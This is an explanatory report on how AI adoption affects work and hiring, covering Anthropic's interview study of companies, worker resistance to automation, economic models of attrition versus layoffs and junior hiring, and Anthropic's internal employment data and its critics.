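Companies can use AI to improve products or create new ones without replacing anyone. If the publisher uses AI to index books it would never have paid an indexer for, readers gain and nobody loses work. Such extra work can be a large part of what people do with AI. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and they estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. They used Claude in 59% of their work, so the extra work was about a sixth of everything they did. They also reported spending somewhat less time on most kinds of task and producing considerably more, but the survey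 did not establish where the saved time went.

### Automation ordered from above

Anthropic describes three patterns of adoption: top-down automation, bottom-up experimentation and reorganising around AI. In the top-down pattern, managers choose a task and automate it with AI, as with the agent that checked documents. They seldom know the task well enough to do this without help from the staff who perform it. The employee who compared helping with such a project to building a coffin was being asked to help automate their own work.

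An expert who refuses openly risks dismissal. A safer way to resist is to describe the standard procedure and leave out the exceptions. An insurance claims handler might explain how to approve a claim but not mention the six situations that always require a phone call. The tool would then work in a demonstration but fail in use, and managers could not easily tell whether the model or the instructions caused the failure.

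Workers outside Anthropic's customer base also resist AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, covers surveys that found both quiet resistance and outright sabotage. The share depends on what a survey counts as sabotage. Lichtenberg also reports a theory from Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo that AI is holding down wages without reducing the number of jobs. If Slok is right, workers have a reason to resist even where nobody expects layoffs.

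Managers also used AI to automate supervision. In one case that ifanr describes, a supervisor begins each day by reading an AI-generated report on employees' workloads and error rates, and can immediately ask anyone who slowed down during a particular hour to explain why. An engineering executive told the interviewers that employees now have to make their work clear to the boss's AI agent as well as to the boss. *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched.

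Hourly reports may well help a company catch people who are doing very little. They also make it risky to spend an afternoon trying out a new tool, because it will look unproductive and the supervisor will see any time the tool later saves. Employees who are monitored this closely may run fewer of the experiments that benefited other companies.

### Experiments by individual staff

In the bottom-up pattern, employees find their own uses for AI. Two equity partners at a law firm called an assistant named Mark into their office to discuss his use of AI. He thought he was about to lose his job, but the partners had noticed that the letters he drafted with AI were better than his colleagues' and wanted to know how he wrote his prompts. He declined to tell them, saying the method was his secret.

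Mark had good reason to refuse to share his method. His letters stood out only while his colleagues could not write equally good ones, and the firm would have gained far more from the method than he would. But because he refused, the firm got better work from one assistant rather than from the whole office.

Other employees didn't disclose the time AI saved them because they wanted to keep it free, such as those who spent the ten hours they saved each week walking their dogs. A private equity manager suspected that some employees at his portfolio companies were effectively working half days. Managers can't report time that employees hide, so the 7% figure for direct benefits to employees is probably too low. It also excludes uses that spared people drudgery but that the researchers classified as raising output.

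Some employees were open about what they had gained. Senior engineers at an engineering consultancy were glad to spend less time checking technical standards, and salespeople had fewer customer records to fill in. Staff at a food company thanked an executive because they could finally take a holiday in peace.

### Software that employees built

Many of the experiments produced software. A former airport operations manager used AI to build a program that tracked vehicles. A chemical plant quality inspector with no programming experience made one that monitored filtration rates. ifanr adds that some of these amateur developers didn't know the language they were using was called Python until Claude told them.

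Of the 100 or so examples that the researchers categorised, 80% automated tasks people had been doing by hand, such as updating spreadsheets, drafting meeting notes or chasing up documents, according to Faisal. The other 20% replaced existing software.

One likely reason for the imbalance is that replacing manual work saves more money than replacing a software subscription. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI, but gave up after comparing the cost with that of ready-made products, which charged $30 to $100 a month. A home-made dashboard would have needed someone to maintain it. If an hour of staff time costs $50, two hours of upkeep a month would cost as much as the more expensive product. At the same rate, a tool that saves a clerk five hours of manual work a week is worth about $1,000 a month.

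Tools like these usually take over a small part of many jobs. If ten people in a department each save four hours a week, the department gains the equivalent of one full-time employee, but all ten still have most of their work to do. Their manager has no obvious person to lay off, but if one of them resigned, the department could probably cope without a replacement.

*Anthropic describes current organizational situations* (De Villa, 2026) includes a summary that ChatGPT wrote from the full study. The summary describes an accountant who built a prototype for part of an audit. Putting it into service required an outside supplier, and months later nobody was actively using it. AI-written summaries can contain errors, but this case fits the law firm's experience that building a tool is often easier than keeping it running.

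### Reorganising work around AI

Interviewees tended to rate uses of AI higher when they came with larger changes to how the company worked. Some companies combined several jobs into one. A single employee might do the work of a product manager, designer, developer and tester, taking a product from the first idea to release. Others merged finding new customers, selling to large accounts and providing support after the sale, so that each customer dealt with one person throughout.

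Merging jobs can achieve more than speeding up any one of them, because much of the time a project takes lies outside the task that AI accelerates. Computer scientists describe this limit with Amdahl's law. If a task takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose a new software feature takes 20 working days to reach customers, five of them for writing code. If AI makes the coding five times as fast, p is 0.25 and s is 5, so the whole process becomes only 1.25 times as fast and takes 16 days. Instant coding would still leave 15. But if eight of those days go on waiting for a designer or tester to become free, giving the whole job to one person could cut the total from 16 days to eight.

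The construction company whose AI agent took over the daily progress reports gained in a different way, because its project managers used the time saved to talk to clients about the larger problems on their projects. They had not had enough time for these conversations before, and filling the time with more paperwork would have been worth little to the company. Cawley quotes the study's description of this approach as moving jobs "toward the tasks that AI can't yet accomplish".

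Neither change has to lead to layoffs. The construction managers still have a full day's work. If the software company has enough ideas for four products, its four specialists can each take charge of one. The changes affect the companies' next round of hiring. A construction company whose managers can each handle five sites instead of four can grow from 20 sites to 25 without hiring another manager. The software company will look for someone who can design, build and test, and few beginners can do all three.

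Reorganisation is associated with value, as De Villa's summary notes, but may not have caused it. Companies may have reorganised around the uses that were already working best. Executives who have just reorganised a department also have a motive to say it was worthwhile. The waiting-time arithmetic makes it plausible that reorganisation causes some of the gain, but a proper test would need a comparison with similar teams that received the same tools and kept their old structure.

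### Checking AI's work, and tasks it did not speed up

Employees who produced more with AI sometimes created work for everyone else. The study calls one form of this "Claude grenades". A few heavy users sent the IT team seven pages of AI-generated instructions or had Claude write emails to the whole company, until a colleague announced in a group chat that he would not read them. Sending such a message takes seconds, but working out what it means can take each reader more than ten minutes. If a memo saves its author an hour but takes 12 readers ten minutes each, the company loses an hour overall, even though the author will honestly report a gain.

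At Anthropic itself, Wilmers and colleagues found that non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. At the interviewed companies, obstacles to gains from AI included security checks, scattered data, slow decisions and a shortage of experts to review AI's work. Code review and strategic decisions struggled to keep pace with faster coding.

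AI did not speed up some tasks. One chief technology officer called Claude a terrible product manager because deciding which features matter depends on taste. Anthropic's engineers also mostly kept high-level design for themselves in 2025, and more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work to Claude. Some engineers spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, partly because they had to clean up code they had not written and did not fully understand.

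### Whether these obstacles explain the few layoffs

The obstacles probably prevented some layoffs. Managers have trouble identifying positions they could eliminate when employees hide their spare time. Automating a whole job usually requires help from the person doing it. When colleagues have to check what AI produces, their extra work offsets some of the hours saved.

About 39 companies reported cutting hiring, even though the same obstacles should have limited those cuts too. Unlike layoffs, a hiring freeze doesn't require a manager to find out who has time to spare. If an insurance underwriter resigns and the post stays empty, colleagues with hidden free hours can take over the work without admitting they had any. If they cope, the manager learns that the post was unnecessary. Resistance therefore blocks layoffs more effectively than hiring freezes, which may explain part of the gap between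 the two. Growth must explain another part, because it leaves few surplus staff to lay off.

Most of the obstacles are likely to weaken. A company needs its experts most while it is setting up a workflow. Once one of them has explained the exceptions, the company depends less on the others. Closer monitoring will make spare time harder to hide. The technology has also been improving. In the six months before Anthropic's 2025 study, the number of actions that its coding agent Claude Code completed before needing human input rose from about 10 to about 20. The share of its use for designing and planning code rose from 1% to 10%.

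The work of checking AI output may last longer, because better models also produce more to check. Companies will probably read less of the output as they come to trust it. But a lawyer who files a document in court remains responsible for its mistakes, even if the AI rarely makes them.

A company could also try to win its employees' cooperation. According to De Villa's summary, the researchers suggest sharing the gains with staff, for example through less tedious work, to give them a reason to contribute what they know. The researchers add that this would not guarantee anyone's job. A firm promise of no layoffs would go further, and it would cost a company little if it could save money by recruiting less. Existing staff would then help with automation, while applicants, who had no say in the arrangement, would have fewer jobs to apply for.

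### Training junior lawyers on AI drafts

The law firm that kept its junior lawyers when AI began to write first drafts had to change how it trained them. Juniors had learned to judge legal documents by writing them, and a lawyer who has never written one will struggle to tell a good draft from a bad one. Juniors now learn by revising the AI drafts with senior lawyers.

Reviewing in pairs replaces contact that might otherwise disappear. One Anthropic employee interviewed in 2025 said that junior colleagues came with questions less often because people now tended to ask Claude first. A security engineer there described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of thing a very talented junior might propose, and it took experience to see the problem. A junior lawyer checking a similarly clever but flawed draft alone might well approve it.

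The arrangement uses more of the seniors' time. If a junior used to spend eight hours on a draft and a senior one hour correcting it, the document took nine hours. If each now spends two hours on an AI draft, it takes four, but the senior spends twice as long on it as before. The firm saves time, but the number of juniors it can train depends on how many hours its senior lawyers can spare.

No one will know for years whether these juniors become good senior lawyers, and therefore whether the firm has avoided a long-run loss of expertise. Reviewing contracts may teach them less than drafting did, because they no longer have to think of every clause themselves and can easily overlook a missing one. The firm could have its juniors write some documents without AI, but clients are unlikely to pay for the extra hours.

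## Economic theory: why firms cut hiring before they cut staff

Economists call the expense of changing the size of a workforce an adjustment cost, and it is usually much higher for laying someone off than for leaving a post empty. An employer that lays someone off may owe severance pay and may face a claim for discrimination or unfair dismissal. In the United States, its unemployment insurance taxes generally rise too. Remaining colleagues may lose trust in the firm, and those who can most easily find other work may leave. The firm also loses what the worker knew about its customers and systems. If it later finds that it needed the person, it has to recruit and train a replacement.

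Leaving a post empty avoids these costs. The firm loses only the work a new employee would have done, and if AI can do that work, the loss is small. A firm that needs slightly fewer people therefore has good reason to wait for some employees to resign. Bellmann, Gerner and Upward (2015), in *Job and worker turnover in German establishments*, call this the "attrition channel".

### The value of waiting

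Uncertainty about AI gives firms more reason to keep their current staff. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 50% chance that in six months an AI agent will prove able to do a claims clerk's job. The clerk earns $80,000 a year, a layoff costs $30,000, and finding and training a replacement costs $50,000. As long as the insurer needs the clerk's work, that work is worth the clerk's salary.

If the insurer lays the clerk off now, it pays $30,000 for certain and has an even chance of paying another $50,000 for a replacement, so the expected cost is $55,000. If it waits and the agent succeeds, it pays $40,000 in unnecessary salary plus the $30,000 for the layoff, or $70,000 in total. If it waits and the agent fails, waiting has cost nothing. The expected cost of waiting is therefore $35,000. An immediate layoff is cheaper only when the agent's chance of success exceeds two in three.

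Now suppose the clerk has just resigned. Hiring a successor immediately costs $50,000 and carries a 50% chance of wasting another $40,000 in salary, so the expected cost is $70,000 before any severance. Leaving the post empty costs $50,000 only if the agent fails, so the expected cost is $25,000. The same uncertainty about AI therefore leads the insurer to keep a clerk it already has but not to replace one who leaves.

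Finance theorists call this kind of flexibility a real option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the idea to companies deciding when to install AI. It argues that a firm should expect more than a modest profit before it pays a cost it cannot recover, and that a small trial can be better than waiting because the firm learns how the tool performs in its own business. Similar reasoning applies to layoffs, which are also expensive to reverse. But this protects workers only until a trial shows that the tool can do their jobs, because the firm then has no further reason to wait.

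### Hiring and separations as alternatives

Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger (2011), in *Labor market flows in the cross section and over time*, describe a model in which hiring and firing both cost money and a constant share of staff quits each period. A firm that wants to grow, or to shrink by less than its quit rate, hires people and lays nobody off. A firm that wants to shrink by more than its quit rate stops hiring and makes up the difference with layoffs. Some firms neither hire nor lay off, because their staffing is so close to what they want that adjusting it would cost more than it gained.

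French firms once seemed to fit this model well. In *The Entry And Exit Of Workers And The Growth Of Employment*, Abowd, Corbel and Kramarz (1999) studied French establishments from 1987 to 1990. An establishment hired three people and lost two for every job it added in a year, and hired one and lost two for every job it cut. Departures were the same in both cases, so the whole difference came from hiring.

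However, two-thirds of all hires in those data were on short-term contracts, as Abowd and colleagues noted, and a firm can shrink easily by signing fewer of them. *Are worker flows in France and the US so different?* covers newer data and separates out permanent contracts, for which French firms looked very similar to American ones.

American firms depart from the model. Using quarterly records from 2001 to 2010, Davis and colleagues found that establishments kept hiring while they shrank, partly to replace people who had quit. Layoffs outnumbered quits only at establishments that shrank by more than 20% in a quarter. Bellmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in Germany, which has some of the strictest dismissal rules in the developed world.

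Employers evidently do lay people off when they need to shrink quickly, even where the law makes it expensive. This suggests that Anthropic found few layoffs in its interviews because most of the companies had little need to shrink, rather than because employers are generally unwilling to dismiss people.

### How far hiring can fall before layoffs start

Suppose a firm has 1,000 staff, loses 15% of them a year to attrition and plans to grow to 1,100. After a year 850 of the original staff remain, so it needs 250 hires. If AI lowers the number of staff it needs by 5%, to 1,045, it needs only 195. Hiring falls by 22% and nobody loses a job. Layoffs start only if the firm needs fewer than 850 people, about 23% below its plan.

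Without planned growth, the firm would have less room to reduce its staff without layoffs. It would need 150 hires to stay at 1,000 staff, and the same 5% saving would cut that to 100. Layoffs would start once AI reduced the need for staff by more than 15%, the rate of attrition. The table also includes a firm where only 8% of staff leave each year.

| Planned growth | Attrition | Hires without AI | Hires if AI cuts staff needed by 5% | Fall in hiring | Saving at which layoffs start |
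|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 250 | 195 | 22% | 22.7% |
| none | 15% | 150 | 100 | 33% | 15% |
| 10% | 8% | 180 | 125 | 31% | 16.4% |
| none | 8% | 80 | 30 | 63% | 8% |

In general, if g is planned growth, q is the attrition rate and a is the share by which AI reduces the staff needed, then for each current employee the firm hires

(1 + g)(1 − a) − (1 − q)

people. Layoffs start when this is negative, which happens when

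a > (g + q) / (1 + g).

Until then, the percentage fall in hiring equals a divided by that threshold. In the first row, 5% divided by 22.7% gives 22%.

In the table, the same 5% saving cuts hiring by 22% to 63%, so comparing two firms' hiring cuts is a poor way to tell which one benefits more from AI.

### When layoffs would follow

The speed of AI's progress matters as much as its eventual extent. If AI reduces the work at the firm with no planned growth by 5% a year for ten years, the firm can shrink from 1,000 people to about 600 without layoffs, because more people leave each year than it needs to lose. If the whole reduction came in a single year, the firm would have to lay off about 250 people.

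Weak demand for the firm's product leaves less room to absorb AI's labor savings by cutting hiring. Suppose sales fall and the firm would need only 900 people next year even without AI. With 15% attrition it would hire 50, and a 5% labor saving from AI would reduce that to five. Any saving above 5.6% would lead to layoffs, compared with 22.7% when the firm was growing.

Hiring freezes can reduce resignations. New employees are the most likely to leave, because they and their employers are still finding out whether the job suits them. A firm that has hired few people for several years will therefore probably lose fewer each year. If many firms freeze hiring at once, their employees also have fewer jobs to move to, so attrition is likely to shrink each firm's workforce more slowly.

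In a recession, demand weakens and fewer people resign. If falling sales mean the 1,000-person firm needs 5% fewer people, and attrition drops to 8%, it has 920 people left at the end of the year and would need 950 without AI. The 5% saving from AI lowers that need to about 902, so the firm lays off about 18 people. Without the recession, the same technology would have caused no layoffs.

For this reason, Davis and colleagues expect mild and deep recessions to affect hiring and layoffs differently. A mild recession moves many firms from growth to roughly no growth, which cuts hiring sharply but causes few layoffs, while in a deep one many firms need to cut more jobs than attrition can, so they lay people off. In the United States, layoffs jumped in late 2008 and early 2009 while quits fell. If another deep recession came after several years of AI adoption, some of the people laid off would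 lose their jobs because of AI, but it would be hard to tell which people those were.

Layoffs can also occur well below the threshold if AI affects only part of the firm. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 employees process invoices and AI halves the number needed for that work. The firm needs only 5% fewer people overall, but after 15% attrition 85 invoice clerks remain, 35 more than it needs. It also has to hire 135 people to replace those who left other departments. Unless it can retrain the clerks for some of these jobs, it will lay people off and recruit at the same time. Bellmann and colleagues give such differences between jobs as one reason German firms could not rely on attrition even for small reductions.

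### How lower costs can raise employment

All these calculations hold the firm's sales fixed, but in the Jevons argument that Amodei borrowed, sales grow as prices fall. If AI reduces the labour needed for each unit by 20%, sales must rise by 25% to keep everyone employed, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Where wages are half of total cost, the price can fall by about 10%, or less if the AI is expensive. Employment then rises only if a 10% price cut raises sales by more than 25%.

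Custom software might meet that test, because many small businesses want it but cannot afford it. Statutory audits probably would not, because companies do not buy more of them when the price falls. One accounting firm could still expand by taking clients from its rivals, but that would move jobs between firms without adding any. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that firms adopting enterprise AI increased employment by 10% over the next two years, but those firms may have been growing already.

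Even where demand responds, the new jobs may come after the cuts. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models an economy in which AI makes existing work cheaper at once, while firms need time to develop new products and find customers for them. In the model, a sudden gain in efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6% immediately. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hours fall by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. Hours may still be lower in the long run because richer households choose to work less.

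Many of the new jobs may also be at other companies. Esposito and Zhang calculate that between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, newly founded American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms had a net loss of almost a million. Firms founded in 1978 or later employed 42% of private-sector workers by 1998. So an established company could be right that it needs fewer people because of AI, even if the economy as a whole does not.

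This history does not establish that AI will follow the same course. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that job flows up to early 2026 fit both their model and the possibility that AI has had no effect on payrolls.

### Why employers cut junior hiring first

Adjustment costs alone put young people at a disadvantage, because a hiring cut affects only people looking for a job, including almost everyone leaving education. Earlier technologies sometimes had the same effect. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) cites research showing that robots in German industry mainly reduced openings for young workers, whereas automation in the Netherlands displaced existing employees. The paper's own results for an AI coding assistant are closer to the German case.

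This does not explain why firms would prefer an experienced applicant to a beginner. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, set out four mechanisms that could reduce the demand for juniors:

- Productivity: AI often helps beginners most, so a firm needs fewer of them for the same output.
- Task substitution: juniors do much of the simple research, summarising and basic analysis that AI does well. The firm has less reason to hire them because AI does those tasks itself.
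- Seniorisation: the firm keeps its entry-level posts but fills them with harder work. It now wants a beginner who can judge evidence and deal with clients, which rules out many who would once have qualified.
- Complementarity between senior staff and AI: an experienced researcher who used to hand work to three juniors and check it now hands it to AI and checks that.

Learning to use AI well may help a graduate if seniorisation is the main mechanism, but if the main mechanism is task substitution, the graduate would do better to look for work that AI does badly.

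Rost and Stephany tested the importance of task difficulty in an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity in entry-level work. About half of the managers, chosen at random, read about standardised tasks such as data maintenance, and the rest read about tasks that required judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. The managers rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

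The average was 3.2 for standardised tasks and about half a point lower for complex ones. Both descriptions concerned entry-level work, so the difference came from the tasks, not the label "junior". This supports task substitution but does not rule out the productivity mechanism, because respondents were asked to compare AI with a new employee, not to estimate how many juniors a firm would need if they all used AI.

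The evidence on complementarity was mixed. Managers thought human checking was slightly more important for complex tasks, as one would expect if senior staff supervise AI. But more managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced workers over the next two years (25%) than to increase it (10%). For beginners, the figures were 31% and 5.5%. Most expected no effect on either group. Experienced workers would gain relative to beginners, but mainly because firms would cut hiring of beginners more.

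Among firms whose revenue had fallen and which expected it to fall further, 42% thought AI would reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with neither sustained growth nor sustained decline. This fits the staffing arithmetic, in which weak demand magnifies the effect of any saving. The same gap would appear if managers blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

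The experiment recorded what managers said they would do in a hypothetical situation, with no wages or budget to consider. The hiring forecasts, like Anthropic's two-thirds figure, are based on counts of firms, not people.

### How skills could be lost

Fewer entry-level jobs could eventually mean fewer skilled workers. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) shows that skills could decline even if just as many young people find work. The model concerns tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people cannot fully write down and must learn by working with someone who has it.

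Ide makes several strong assumptions. People work for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Experts need several novices to do the routine tasks that machines cannot do. Novices have no savings, and they cannot borrow to pay for training because a lender cannot repossess what they learn. Wages cannot fall below zero, so the most a novice can offer a good mentor is free labour, and the best experts have more applicants than places.

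Suppose an expert with a skill level of 100 trains ten novices, and AI then takes over the work of four. Those four find jobs with a level-60 expert who previously could not attract novices at an affordable wage. Everyone has a job and total output rises. But when the ten become experts, their average skill is 84 instead of 100, and the four weaker ones will pass on less to their own novices. Growth slows because the best methods spread more slowly. The four would have paid out of their future earnings to stay with the better expert, but they had no way to do so.

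AI can also have the opposite effect. If it frees enough of the top expert's time to run two projects at once, each with six novices, 12 people learn from that expert instead of ten. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI points more towards displacement, but nobody has yet tracked which mentors the affected young workers ended up with.

The most questionable assumption, made in Ide's basic model, is that every routine task gives a novice the same access to the expert's knowledge. Ide considers tasks with no learning value in an extension of the model. If AI takes over mainly the tasks that teach little, a firm could hire fewer novices and train each of them better. The law firm that had juniors revise AI drafts alongside senior lawyers was trying to preserve the juniors' access to expert knowledge.

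*Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models how many people firms train. Each firm has a fixed number of tasks, and juniors who do them have a certain chance of becoming senior. Suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks, ten seniors who can each do 40 and 30 juniors who can each do 20. If AI makes everyone 50% more productive, the seniors can do 600 tasks, and the firm needs about 13 juniors for the other 400. Each task takes a third less labour, but the firm cuts its junior posts by more than half.

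Firms in the model can hire and fire freely, so firing costs don't explain this result. Juniors bear the whole reduction because trained seniors are scarce and firms compete to employ all of them. A "lost cohort" then misses its chance to learn, which makes seniors scarcer still, and the next cohort benefits as firms recruit juniors in large numbers again. If AI only raises productivity, the ratio of juniors to seniors eventually returns to its old level. If AI also helps juniors learn faster, firms permanently need fewer juniors per senior.

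Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, simulates a firm where the pressure later shifts to senior staff. In every version of the simulation where junior employment has a low point, it comes in 2027. After that, juniors with AI take over work that used to need seniors, and the junior share of the workforce rises from 58% to 66% by 2035. The firm runs short of seniors from 2032, but the loss of output is only 1.5% by 2035, before reaching 9% by 2050. A manager who judged the policy on its first few years would see only savings. These dates depend heavily on how quickly AI absorbs experts' judgement, which nobody has measured, so Catrinescu had to assume a rate.

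## Records of one company: hiring at Anthropic itself

Anthropic has also studied its own hiring, using staff records. Wilmers and colleagues published the results in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* on 16 October 2026. The interview study's three authors all worked on it, along with Regina Catipon.

The researchers used personnel records, logs of how employees used Claude, measures of output in several jobs, staff surveys, calendars, messaging patterns and interviewers' scorecards for applicants. They also interviewed 17 employees. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed summary on a Korean developers' forum, Anthropic released only charts and aggregate figures, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

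### The fall in the junior share

| Junior workers as a share of | Early 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical hires | 27% | 9% |
| Technical staff | 21% | 14% |
| Non-technical hires | little different | 26% |
| Non-technical staff | little different | 25% |

Only 6% of technical job advertisements were for juniors by mid-2026, according to PyTorchKR. Companies advertise before they hire, so the junior share of hires may have fallen further since.

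In January 2026, managers in the core technical departments began to discuss needing fewer juniors. Teams that used Claude heavily had found they could leave more of their coding and bug-finding to it, and each new model strengthened that view. One employee said the kind of performance engineer the company wanted had changed almost overnight. By April, engineering and research teams had made junior posts a lower priority.

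In a survey that month, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they were "hiring less due to AI", as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). Most managers said AI had changed the skills they looked for.

### Why a falling share need not mean fewer juniors

A company that makes 100 technical hires, 27% of them junior, hires 27 juniors. If it later makes 300 technical hires and 9% are junior, it again hires 27, even though the junior share has fallen by two-thirds. With the same 9% share, it would hire 18 juniors, a third fewer than before, if technical hiring had only doubled, and 36 if it had quadrupled.

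The published figures do not show which of these cases fits Anthropic. Token Runner quotes the authors as writing that the company "has tripled in size in the last year" and that technical hiring "has continued growing in absolute terms", but they do not give the number of junior hires.

They are enough, however, to estimate how the number of juniors changed. Technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce. For every 100 people at the start, Anthropic had 61 technical employees, of whom 21%, or about 13, were juniors. After the company tripled, it had 300 people for every original 100, including 168 technical employees, about 24 of them juniors. The periods behind these figures do not match exactly, but even if the company had only doubled, the 13 juniors would have become 16. Anthropic therefore almost certainly employs more junior engineers and researchers than it did in early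 2025.

If juniors had kept their 27% share of 300 hires, they would have got 81 jobs rather than 27. The company filled the other 54 posts with more experienced people, so these were not avoided hires. The change in shares therefore shows little about whether AI reduced total hiring.

The managers' survey is better evidence on the total, but like the customer interviews, it relies on guesses about how much companies would have hired without AI. If Anthropic had been one of the 58 companies, its managers' answers could have placed it among those that hired less because of AI, even though its workforce had tripled.

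The researchers also compared Anthropic's revenue per employee with Google's in 2003 and Meta's in 2009, when those companies were in their fifth year. Adjusted for inflation, Anthropic's was two to four times as high. This fits the idea that AI lets a company grow with fewer people, but revenue per employee is a poor measure of labour saved, because an AI developer has to spend much of its revenue on computing and its headcount leaves out outsourced work. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article by 腾讯科技, the technology news arm of the Chinese company Tencent, lists AI assistants, automated reviews and outsourced support requests among the ways Anthropic has kept its administrative staff small.

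### Six agent hours for every employee hour

By August 2026, according to Wilmers and colleagues, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research department, the ratio was 19 to one.

The agent hours come from sessions that an employee started and directed. They include the time an agent spends generating text and using software tools, plus the time of any other agents it starts, but exclude waits of more than 30 minutes. Three agents running at once for an hour count as three hours. The researchers estimated employee hours by multiplying headcount by 40 hours a week. If employees worked 50 hours a week, the ratio would be 4.8 to one.

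The typical employee may run fewer than six agents, because a few heavy users can raise the average to six. In a team of five, one person running 30 agents all week would produce that average even if the other four used none.

The ratio also doesn't mean that agents do six-sevenths of the work. An engineer might have ten agents try ten solutions to a problem and throw nine away. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that waiting for a person took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. If the agent hours include the shorter waits, the ratio overstates how long agents were working. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also notes that the authors never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

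The ratio is good evidence that Anthropic uses agents very heavily. It cannot be converted into a number of jobs.

### How the researchers tried to isolate AI's effect

Output per person rose while Anthropic was growing quickly, so some of the rise might have happened without agents. To separate the two, the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not yet done so. An engineer counted as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The comparison is a form of difference-in-differences, which sets the change in one group against the change in another over the same period. In its simplest form the model is

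output = engineer's usual level + effect of the month + β × adoption + error,

where adoption is 0 before an engineer starts using agents and 1 afterwards. The first term allows for some engineers always writing more code than others, the second for anything that affects everyone in a given month, such as a product launch. What remains, β, is the estimated effect of adoption. For example, if adopters went from 20 code changes a month to 60 while the others went from 20 to 30, the estimate would be 30 extra changes rather than 40.

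Adopters' output of code rose sharply. To check whether the agents were producing poor code, the researchers compared code the same person wrote by hand and through an agent, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. The two kinds were equally likely to be deleted or reversed within 90 days.

The paper cautions that "tool adoption is not random". An engineer might start using an agent because a large coding project has just begun, and would have written more code that month anyway. Colleagues without agents might also write less because they are reviewing the adopters' extra code, which would make the gap look wider. The quality check has a similar problem, because engineers choose which tasks to hand over. Anthropic found in a 2025 study that its staff tended to give Claude tasks that were easy to check.

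More important for this subject, the comparison measures output, not hiring. There is no Anthropic without agents to compare hiring against, so the evidence for a link between AI and junior jobs comes from the managers' explanations, the timing and differences between kinds of work.

The differences between departments and roles point towards AI. The junior share of hires fell by 18 percentage points in technical departments and hardly changed elsewhere. A chart reproduced by 腾讯科技 shows that the number of juniors grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work. But those roles may differ in other ways, since complex work often needs experience with or without AI.

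Non-technical employees use agents too, so adopting AI does not always reduce the junior share. Sales staff closed more deals after they started using agents. One account manager estimated that Claude had automated about 20% of routine work, such as drafting emails and updating customer records, and another interviewee used the time saved to hold 30% more client meetings. If each salesperson brings in more business and there are still customers to win, the company has reason to keep hiring salespeople. Hiring in sales, finance and recruiting grew faster than technical hiring.

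### Could Anthropic simply have become more attractive to senior staff?

In early 2025 Anthropic was much smaller and had much lower revenue. As its revenue and reputation grew, it could presumably attract experienced engineers who would once have turned it down. A manager who can choose among such applicants may hire fewer beginners even if AI has not changed the work.

This explanation probably accounts for some of the fall, but it does not easily explain why the junior share stayed level in non-technical departments, where a famous employer should also attract experienced applicants. It might still be right if the company's appeal grew most among engineers, who are especially drawn to jobs at a leading AI developer.

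The decline in the junior share at Anthropic may partly continue a wider trend that began earlier. ITPro's *‘I don’t think this is on people’s radar’* cites data from the investment firm SignalFire showing that technology companies hired markedly fewer recent graduates in 2024 than in 2023. Promotions could also explain some of the fall in the junior share of staff, since an engineer who moves up a grade stops counting as junior, but they cannot explain the fall in the junior share of hires.

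Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark attributes the preference for experience to AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes him as saying "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". An experienced researcher used to need a large team to run experiments, and Claude now does much of that work. This is the complementarity between senior staff and AI that Rost and Stephany described, though Clark is an executive at the company that sells the AI.

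The scorecards offer some support. The researchers used an automated classifier to analyse interviewers' notes on several thousand people hired since 2024. In technical hiring, interviewers wrote more over time about autonomy and judgement relative to specialist knowledge. Mentions of skill with AI tools rose from about 5% to 15% of assessments for technical posts, and from about 7% to 28% for other posts. However, the notes cover only people who got the job, and the share of juniors among technical hires fell over the period. Interviewers naturally write more about judgement when they assess someone with 15 years' experience, so part of the shift may reflect more experienced hires rather than a new standard.

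### The critics and the stock-market listing

A week after publication, the Guardian quoted researchers who doubted the study's purpose and framing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) summarises their objections. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said the study read like the work of "a company that wants to sell shares" and noted that no outside auditor had assessed it. The Guardian had reported that Anthropic could list on the stock market as early as November, and some AI researchers saw the study as an attempt to raise the company's valuation.

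Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "shortsighted" to shift software development to AI while hiring fewer beginners, and found it strange to describe human attention as a "bottleneck".

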